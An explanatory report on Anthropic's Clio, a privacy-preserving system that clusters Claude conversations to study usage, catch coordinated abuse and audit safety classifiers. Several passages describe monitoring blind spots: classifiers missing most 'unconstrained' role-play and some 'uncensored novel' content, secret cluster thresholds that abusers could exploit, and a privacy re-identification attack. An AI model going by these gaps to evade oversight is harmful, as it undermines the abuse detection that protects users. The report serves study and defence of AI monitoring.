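# Clio: Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis of how Claude is used and misused

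## How does Clio find patterns in conversations, and what is meant to keep them private?

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to learn what people do with its AI model, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Claude writes a sentence or two about each conversation in a large sample, software groups the sentences that are close in meaning, and Claude then describes each group. Analysts see only those descriptions. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design and first results, and a shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), appeared on 12 December 2024. The system is now called Anthropic Insights, as Anthropic (2026) explains in an account of opening it to outside researchers. It is still in use, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on a run over 250,000 conversations.

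Clio addresses a problem that every chatbot provider faces. The provider holds the best evidence of how people use its model, since every conversation passes through its servers, but people share personal and business secrets in those conversations. There are also far too many to read, with users sending millions of messages a day, and some would distress whoever had to review them. Public collections of chats are a poor substitute. WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations, came from people whom researchers attracted with free access to OpenAI's models, and it leans toward casual and creative use. Testers working before release can check only for the uses and abuses they have thought of. Clio draws its categories from the conversations themselves, so an analyst can find uses that nobody predicted.

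### From a conversation to a map

A Clio run starts with a random sample of conversations. For published research, Tamkin and colleagues sampled from free and paid consumer accounts on Claude.ai and left out business customers. They either drew conversations with equal probability or drew individual replies by Claude and kept the conversations containing them. The second method favours long conversations because they contain more replies. An analyst can also narrow the sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, the question was whether the conversation related to US politics or voting, even loosely.

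Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of each conversation in the sample, such as its topic, language or number of turns. A simple program can count turns, but for most other facets a model has to read the conversation. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. When a facet calls for an open-ended answer, Haiku writes a summary of at most two sentences, in English whatever language the user wrote in.

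One of the WildChat conversations Tamkin and colleagues print shows what happens at each stage. The user wanted a social media caption for a short video titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing". Clio's summary describes a request for a caption about "the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses", which is broader than video marketing. The error is small, but the later stages cannot correct it because they work only from the summary.

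Next, a separate language model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. The model was trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, even when they share few words. The caption request is therefore near other caption requests and far from trigonometry homework.

The k-means algorithm divides the points into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k. It places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to minimise the sum of ‖x − c(x)‖², where x is the embedding of a summary and c(x) is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe the space of conversations as a continuum, so the borders between clusters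 depend partly on the choice of k. They raise k with the size of the sample, sometimes to many thousands, and keep the exact values secret because an abuser who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity could be carried out without showing up as its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the cluster descriptions. For each cluster, it receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that lie closest to its centre, which show the model what it has to distinguish the cluster from. It returns a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The caption request was placed in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which is so general that the mistake in the summary no longer matters.

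Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list might not fit into Claude's input. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to reflect the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this process until the top level is short enough. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next, (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L−1)) for L levels, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 base clusters and 10 top categories has 100 categories in the middle.

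Clio grouped the caption cluster under "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", and grouped that category under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". Because Clio moves whole clusters up together, a caption for somebody's holiday photo would also count as business marketing if it fell into the same base cluster. The top-level categories are therefore less precise than the clusters beneath them.

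Analysts explore the result as a tree or as a map. For the map, a method called UMAP reduces the 768 dimensions to two and is designed to keep nearby points together. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, for example to see which clusters contain a lot of Spanish. The map is only for viewing and doesn't affect the published figures.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Of that, $45.00 pays for Haiku to read the conversations and extract one open-ended facet from each. The $3.75 for cluster descriptions looks too low. They assume 1,000 clusters and summaries of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 100 summaries per cluster, the input would be ten million tokens, but they list one million. Correcting this would add $27 and leave the total under $80.

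### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organisation such as a business with 15 staff. They use four layers of protection, reasoning that if one layer misses a detail, another will probably catch it.

The first layer of privacy protection is an instruction in Haiku's summary prompt to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all other proper nouns. If the user in the caption example had named a shop, the summary should have mentioned only a small business.

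After clustering, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. It counts accounts because one person can have a hundred conversations about the same private matter. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the minimums. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company now drops some undersized clusters and merges others, and it plans to raise the minimums substantially after an audit by Imperial College London.

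The third layer repeats the instruction to omit private information, this time for the model that writes the cluster descriptions. It is hard to judge how strong this layer is, because Tamkin and colleagues report the instruction in their text, but the prompt they print for this step does not contain it. The instruction may be in a slot for extra criteria that they leave mostly blank, but the one criterion they quote concerns only the style of the cluster's name.

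Finally, the privacy auditor, a prompted model, scores each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

| Score | What the text gives away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or a very small group | A named person has launched a line of cheese |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | A jingle for a startup, with the startup's name |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio |
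| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of added context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | No one | An analogy for lists and sets in Python |

Anthropic also restricts access to the raw conversations. Clio processes them in an environment that only a few authorised staff can enter, and only the clusters leave it. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the auditor so that those staff can trace results to accounts.

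Clio's design has changed little since 2024, and Anthropic describes the current prompts as substantially the same. But it seems to have dropped the restriction on analysis by geography. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support this, whereas the 2026 midterms analysis reports figures for the United States alone.

### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Privacy researchers distinguish safeguards that seem to work from provable guarantees. Clio does not offer either of the two best-known guarantees, k-anonymity and differential privacy.

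Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, defined k-anonymity, the older of the two. A data release is k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others in it. In a hospital table with k = 5, every combination of age band, sex and postcode that appears would have to be shared by at least five patients.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what comes out. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

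Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including a person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. Procedures usually meet the condition by adding random noise to counts, so a published number barely depends on whether any one person is in the data.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that privacy guarantees such as k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to Clio because it produces rich text. K-anonymity compares people on a fixed set of columns, which free-text descriptions don't have. Differential privacy would need a limit on how much one conversation could change the probability of every text the model might write, but a language model can always copy a striking detail from one of the 50 summaries it is given. The minimum cluster size is similar to k-anonymity but weaker. It ensures that many accounts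 contributed to a cluster, but a phrase in the description can still come from just one of them.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a Google system that gets around this difficulty by grouping conversations and picking out common keywords with differentially private methods. The model that writes the descriptions sees only the keywords, so the privacy guarantee holds even if that model makes mistakes. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends on models removing private details correctly. But the Google system loses detail, and a stricter privacy setting produced fewer and less precise clusters and covered fewer topics. Anthropic chose richer descriptions and set out to show by measurement that they were safe.

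### Anthropic's own privacy test

Tamkin and colleagues ran the privacy auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three points in the pipeline, and counted a score of 1 or 2 as containing private information. About 10% of the raw conversations (roughly 500) met that threshold, as did about 1.5% of the summaries (about 75). None of the cluster descriptions did; almost all scored 5 and a few scored 4. The sample size is uncertain, because the paper's table of runs lists 25,000 conversations for this test and the difference is not explained. With that sample, the counts would be about 2,500 and 375.

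The instruction to omit identifying details cut the rate of private summaries by about 85%, to 1.5%, which later layers still need to catch. If those summaries were spread evenly, a random draw of 50 would include at least one about 53% of the time. So in about half of all clusters, the model that writes the description would be given identifying information and would have to leave it out. It should usually do so, because the description is meant to cover what the summaries have in common, and a single name is not a common theme.

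The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts clusters, not conversations. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many clusters the test produced. Their cost estimate uses 100 conversations per cluster, and at that rate 5,000 conversations would yield 50 descriptions. With no failures among 50, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. With 25,000 conversations and 250 descriptions, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. A large run produces thousands of clusters, so even that lower rate could mean dozens of leaks.

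A more basic problem is that the auditor is both the last layer of protection and the instrument that measures whether the protection works. Tamkin and colleagues do not make clear whether they took the last measurement before or after the auditor had removed anything. If it was after, a score of zero was almost guaranteed, because the auditor was rechecking what it had already let through. If it was before, the score does reflect the other three layers, but only to the extent that the auditor can detect identifying details. The auditor also runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that writes the descriptions, so a detail that Sonnet fails to recognise as identifying when it writes may well get past it again when it audits. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that failures could be correlated across stages.

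The auditor's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, 630 with private information and 607 without, and it sorted 98% of them correctly, which leaves about 25 errors. They do not say how many of these were leaks that the auditor missed and how many were false alarms. If all 25 were missed leaks, the auditor would have overlooked about 4% of the private examples, which is still a good result.

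The larger doubt is that the private examples were artificial. Anthropic's researchers made them by using models and human annotators to edit fictional private details into clean cluster descriptions from a real run. This tests whether the auditor notices an inserted name or address, but real leaks can be subtler. A rare job, a medical condition and an unusual family situation may together identify one person even if none of them would alone, and nobody knows how many such leaks the auditor would catch.

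The auditor scores a text on whether it identifies someone, regardless of how sensitive the text is. One worked example in its prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the correct score is 5, the safest. Sexual role-play with themes of non-consent also scores 5. This fits the auditor's purpose, since a description doesn't expose anyone if readers can't tell who it is about. But someone who already knows a friend's age, sex and one symptom could recognise that friend in a description that doesn't name them, and learn the diagnosis from it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, gave their attacker just those three facts when they tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats.

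## What has Clio shown about how people use Claude, and how reliable are its figures?

Anthropic's first large study with Clio covered one million conversations that took place on free and Pro accounts at Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024. Clio sorted them by the task the user wanted done, and the ten largest categories accounted for about 61% of the total. Tamkin and colleagues reported these shares:

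| Task category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile application development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
| Advanced AI and machine learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps and cloud infrastructure | 3.9% |
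| Digital marketing and search engine optimisation | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 3.5% |

The programming categories (web, AI and cloud) add up to about 20%, and so do the writing categories (content creation, academic writing and digital marketing), so which use ranks first depends on how the categories are grouped. The sample also left out business customers and developers who connect their own software to Claude, so programming's share of all Claude use was probably higher than in the sample.

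Clio also found clusters that few survey designers would have thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues list dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry", a popular test that language models used to fail. In another cluster, people had Claude run tabletop role-playing games.

To compare languages, Tamkin and colleagues used a separate sample of 2.28 million conversations from 24 October to 13 November 2024. For each cluster, they divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample, so a ratio of 2 means the language was twice as common in that cluster as in the whole sample. Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than others to be about elder care. Economic theory, anime and manga were more common in conversations in languages other than English.

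These ratios show which uses are distinctive of a language, and these may be very different from its speakers' most common uses. A cluster can have five times the usual share of Japanese conversations and still contain a tiny fraction of all Japanese conversations. The sampling method also favoured long conversations, and several clusters can cover the same subject with different mixes of languages. The results are therefore better as leads for further research than as measurements of cultural difference.

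Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds a million conversations from a website where visitors compare models. Programming made up 15–25% of each, much as on Claude.ai, but the other uses differed. WildChat contained a large number of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were testing what the models would do, and one large cluster was called "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Using that dataset to estimate how Claude's customers behave would greatly overestimate how many of them try to provoke it.

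### Newer figures from the Economic Index

The October 2024 shares are now two years old. Anthropic publishes more recent figures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how AI affects work. The newest is the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026); in mid-November, Anthropic's page for the series still gave 26 June as its last update. The report credits "our privacy-preserving system" without naming Clio. Its use of "request clusters" is consistent with Clio but doesn't confirm that Clio was used.

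For the June report, Claude labelled each conversation by its main output. The data cover ordinary chats and Cowork, where Claude carries out longer tasks. About 93% of conversations had an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

The 2024 study sorted conversations by task and the 2026 report sorts them by output, so comparing that sixth with the 2024 table can't show whether programming declined. Programmers have also been moving elsewhere, including to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software with less supervision. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was continuing to shift from Claude.ai to automated use through other software. The remaining use of Claude.ai was more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up 19%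 of traffic in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025. These tasks are much narrower than the 2024 categories, so the 19% isn't comparable with the earlier 61%.

Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, whereas earlier reports in the series used seven-day samples. Continuous sampling shows how use changes with the time of day and the calendar. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Because it is already known when people cook and file their taxes, these results are a useful check on Claude's labels. If the labels were mostly noise, they would not follow the calendar so closely.

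The June report also suggests that the product affects how much people delegate. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median was a single prompt.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, Anthropic chose the questions in all of these studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (26 August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

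Each group wrote its own facets and tried them on WildChat, where it could compare the answers with the conversations. Anthropic then ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026, reviewed every cluster by hand, and gave the groups only the descriptions and counts. Anthropic says its contracts let it review the work for risks to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information, and inaccuracies. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of Clio's methods but had no say over the conclusions.

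Anthropic redacted or removed a small part of the open-ended results:

| Group | Conversations studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet, which Anthropic withheld entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Accounts also differ on what Anthropic removed. Anthropic writes that it shared the vast majority of misuse clusters and redacted only those that revealed how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford group's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Either way, the data released to researchers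 are a poor basis for counting misuse.

The Stanford group asked how much was at stake in the work people brought to Claude. They counted a task as consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo, or could cause serious financial or operational harm. Of the conversations that Claude could assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, meaning errors could have severe consequences. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%.

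About 37% of all conversations involved consequential tasks, whereas Anthropic's summary puts the share at over half. Shao and colleagues found no actionable task in 34% of conversations, and the 56% figure for consequential tasks applies only to the rest. The definition of "consequential" is also broad enough that a routine email to a client could qualify.

Shao and colleagues also found that people led the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations. Claude did most or all of the work in about 18%, though the figure was 59% for slide decks. People usually reworked what Claude gave them. About half of conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. Conversations got longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones.

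Oxford and METR have released only early results, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic's page still described both papers as unfinished. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. So far it has found that people tend to be more positive when Claude is warm and to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. It is unclear which causes which, since a cheerful user may also draw warmer replies. Claude also rated both sides from the same transcript, so its overall impression of a conversation could have influenced both ratings and made the link look stronger than it is.

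METR estimates how much time coding agents save by asking Claude how long each task would have taken without AI and comparing that with the time the task actually took. Its early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But the correlation shows only that Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated savings would be far too large.

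### How accurately does Clio sort topics?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics and had people check its work on real ones. For the artificial test, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian, so Clio was not much worse in less widely spoken languages.

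Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about these topics, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

The test was easier than real use. Claude wrote each conversation to fit a single topic, while real users change the subject. More importantly, Clio was given the correct list of 20 topics, whereas with real data it also has to create the categories. When Tamkin and colleagues had it do so for the artificial conversations, most of the results were sensible, but it put many conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The 94% therefore does not apply directly to the 2024 table.

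To check Clio on real data, reviewers first examined its summaries of 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful. They judged 96% of all the summaries accurate, but only 93% of those for the random conversations. Because there were only 100 random conversations, the true figure for them could be about 86% to 97%. Most errors occurred in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the subjects discussed. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly 90% of randomly chosen conversations have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

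Clio's accuracy is good enough to estimate the rough shares of common topics. If a topic makes up 10% of conversations and Clio misplaces 3% of those, the topic's measured share falls by 0.3 percentage points, but it probably gains a similar amount from other conversations wrongly placed in it.

Small differences between shares are less reliable. With a million conversations, random sampling moves a 7% share by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the boundaries between clusters matter much more. Anthropic warns in its guidance for research partners that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and Clio has to assign each of them to one cluster. Neither the 2024 tests nor the guidance measures how much the shares vary between runs, so the gap between academic writing (7.2%) and education (7.1%)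 may not reflect a real difference.

### Why judgements about behaviour are less reliable

The accuracy figures come from facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic advises against citing them for facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, which were not validated in the original tests. The Oxford study and much of the Stanford study depend on such judgements.

The wording of a question can create a false finding. If researchers define a facet as what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might record someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because they seem to prefer sitting still. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option, or to select relevant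 conversations with a separate classifier before clustering.

Clio also tends to "assume the worst". Claude writes cluster descriptions from a prompt stating that those which clearly identify harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps Anthropic's safety staff, who would rather look at a false alarm than miss a real problem, but it distorts research. Clio can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The 2024 manual review found a similar tendency in the earlier step of summarising conversations. When a summary left out part of a long conversation, it usually kept the more harmful requests. These errors mostly overstate harm, so a larger sample will not average them out.

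They matter most for rare behaviour. If a share p of conversations involves some harm, Claude recognises a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the measured rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

If 1% of conversations were harmful, and Claude caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, the measured rate would be 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. More than three-quarters of the flagged conversations would be harmless. The size of a cluster with an alarming name is therefore weak evidence of how common the harm is, although the cluster can still show what kind of harm to look for.

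Anthropic recommends fixed categories rather than open-ended clusters for estimating how common something is. Most of the Stanford group's headline figures come from fixed categories, which avoids the problem of shifting boundaries, but Claude still has to apply the categories correctly. Shao and colleagues checked each facet against their own labels on only ten WildChat conversations. Claude's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the prompts until all ten matched. They used the same ten conversations to improve the prompts and to test them, and even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

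They then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the available categories, using

H_norm = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i and K is the number of categories. A score of 0 means that every answer was the same, and 1 means that the answers were spread evenly. Task criticality scored 0.75. This shows that Claude was not giving one answer to everything, but labels assigned at random would score close to 1, so the measure cannot show that the answers were right.

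WildChat was also an imperfect place to test questions. Anthropic found that some of its partners' questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, but outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

The comparisons within the Stanford study are probably more reliable than its percentages. If Claude rates every task as somewhat more serious than it is, the 56% will be too high, but legal and financial guidance could still rank above help with coursework. In the link between stakes and conversation length, the length is also exact, because a program can count turns. The link could still be misleading if Claude tends to rate a task as more serious just because a longer conversation gives it more information.

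## What misuse and which classifier errors did Clio find?

In 2024, Anthropic's enforcement staff used Clio to find networks of abusive accounts, watch for unexpected harms around a product launch and an election, and find mistakes in the company's safety classifiers, which are automated filters that flag conversations likely to break its usage policy. Errors that would make a research finding wrong do less damage when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, because a person checks a suspicious cluster before the company acts against any account.

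### How safety runs differ from research runs

When Anthropic runs Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum number of accounts per cluster, which could hide a small group of abusers. It also turns off the privacy auditor, which would delete a cluster whose description named the company behind a scam. Staff can also trace the results to individual accounts and open example conversations from a cluster.

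Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs also cover some API traffic, which reaches Claude through developers' own software. These runs exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain, so Clio can't reveal abuse in those accounts.

The few authorised staff who can see the results look for clusters whose names suggest a violation, such as "incite hateful behavior", an example from Tamkin and colleagues. Designated reviewers may then read the conversations in a secure environment and decide what to do about the accounts. Research runs can also start this process. Some categories in the 2026 pilot with outside researchers described violations, and Anthropic says it routinely passes aggregated data about such findings to its Safeguards team.

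Under the policy that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster alone. In accuracy checks, 3% of conversations were in the wrong cluster, so banning everyone in a cluster of 1,000 conversations would punish the people behind about 30 misplaced ones. Cluster names were also slightly less accurate for flagged conversations (96%) than for random ones (99%), mostly because they were too vague about the type of harm.

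Human review may matter more under Anthropic's current rules. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the previous usage policy provided for penalties if Anthropic learned of a violation, while the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires only that it suspect one. A cluster alone will often be enough to suspect a violation but not to prove it.

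### Abuse that shows up only across accounts

Safety classifiers usually judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss harm that isn't visible in any one of them. In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many different accounts, all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but reviewers investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated network producing spam, and removed them for coordinated abuse.

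Clio could detect the network by comparing conversations across accounts, which showed that many of them were making nearly the same request. A stricter classifier would not have solved the problem, because digital marketing was among the ten largest uses of Claude.ai and a filter that flagged every keyword request would have caught many ordinary marketers.

Tamkin and colleagues report that simpler tools that look for matching text rather than similar meaning would have missed several of the abuse attempts Clio found. But similarity doesn't prove coordination. Thirty students with the same homework might also form a tight cluster, so the reviewers had to look at the accounts themselves.

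The rules on this kind of spam have since become more explicit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines scattered restrictions on fake accounts and deceptive campaigns into one section and also bans manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems rely on. Keyword requests made for such a campaign might now break the rules even without a network of accounts.

Clio's second case involved sexually explicit role-play. Many accounts were using an identical, complex prompt structure, and reviewers found that they were coordinated and systematically breaking the rules. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were working together. Explicit content was also against the policy, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for one violation.

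In the third case, a few accounts produced a large amount of traffic. Reviewers found that the account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission, and removed them. This case shows the value of dropping the minimum cluster size, which is meant to hide small groups of accounts and could have hidden the resellers.

The three cases show that clustering can expose real abuse, but not how reliably. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts were involved, how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, or how long the abuse had gone on before Clio found it, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out what share of coordinated abuse Clio catches.

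### Watching for unforeseen harms

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects new kinds of misuse but doesn't know what form they will take. It did this in October 2024, for example, when it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer, an ability called computer use. Anthropic had tested computer use before the launch but didn't expect to have foreseen every risk. It had Claude pick out conversations that involved the new ability and ran Clio on a large sample of them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the enforcement team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. They don't name any harm that the team discovered this way, so it is hard to tell how much Clio added to the earlier testing.

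Over several months, Anthropic used Clio to monitor for misuse related to the 2024 US elections. It selected conversations related to US politics or voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were plainly benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time. Fears of more dramatic misuse, including targeted disinformation and the impersonation of candidates, had prompted the monitoring.

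Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of Claude.ai conversations touched on the election, and that about two-thirds of those asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. Anthropic took roughly 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings and bans for repeat offenders, but it doesn't say how many of them began with Clio.

Two years later, Anthropic used the system to analyse 250,000 conversations from one week before the 2026 midterms. It published these rates for Claude.ai in the United States:

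| Type of conversation | Share of US conversations | Equivalent number in 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking Claude whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The 0.002% figure is good evidence that detectable violations were rare, but it doesn't show exactly how rare. If it is based on five conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005% through chance alone. Errors by Claude could matter even more. Wrongly labelling one harmless conversation in 50,000 would produce the entire 0.002%, and the figure would omit any violations Claude failed to recognise.

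The October analysis also predates the busiest period. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting had grown about tenfold since October. The report also describes misuse as still rare.

Violations in 2024 are not comparable with those in 2026 because Anthropic has revised its restrictions on political content in every version of the usage policy. A request that violated the policy during one election may have been allowed during the next.

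### Finding errors in the safety classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers can flag harmless conversations (false positives) or miss violating ones (false negatives). Checking for both errors by hand would mean reading huge numbers of conversations, most of them harmless. Tamkin and colleagues instead used Clio to look for groups of conversations on which the classifiers and Claude disagreed.

Anthropic's researchers started with a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5 for how harmful it looked. A friendly chat about books should score 1, a heated but civil political debate 2, and an explicit threat of violence 5. The paper's main text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scoring model, but its technical appendix lists the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

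Clio then sorted the conversations into clusters. For each cluster j, the researchers calculated the mean concern score, cⱼ, and the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged, fⱼ. They compared the two measures using the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(cⱼ − c̄)(fⱼ − f̄) / √[Σ(cⱼ − c̄)² × Σ(fⱼ − f̄)²],

where c̄ and f̄ are the averages across clusters. A value of 1 would mean that the flag rate rose in a perfectly straight line with the concern score, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The result was 0.71, which is a fairly strong correlation but leaves about half of the variation in flag rates unexplained (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50).

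Much of the study's practical value comes from the clusters where Claude's concern scores and the classifiers' flag rates disagreed. The researchers treated a cluster with a high concern score but a low flag rate as a possible group of false negatives. A low score with a high flag rate suggested false positives. Grouping the conversations helped because an engineer can do more with a pattern, such as a classifier wrongly flagging résumés, than with a list of thousands of unrelated mistakes. Grouping probably also raised the correlation, since averaging smooths out random errors in individual scores. The correlation of 0.71 therefore doesn't measure how often Claude and the classifiers agreed about individual conversations.

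These were the main errors that Tamkin and colleagues reported:

| Subject of the conversations | Likely error by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Résumés and job applications | Often flagged, though harmless |
| Programming questions related to security or networking | Flagged as harmful |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged as harmful |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Flagged too often |
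| Translations of sexually explicit content | Often missed |
| An "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged in only 60% of cases |
| "Unconstrained" fictional role-play with sensitive themes | Flagged in only 31% of cases |

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that personal details caused the résumé errors. Résumés are full of names, addresses and similar information, which also often appears in the attempts to target or track people that the classifiers were meant to detect. The programming errors probably had a similar cause, because legitimate questions about network security or collecting data from websites can resemble preparations for hacking.

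The evidence for false positives is convincing even without the concern scores. Improving a résumé or calculating a paladin's sword damage is obviously harmless, so a cluster of such conversations with a high flag rate almost certainly contains classifier errors.

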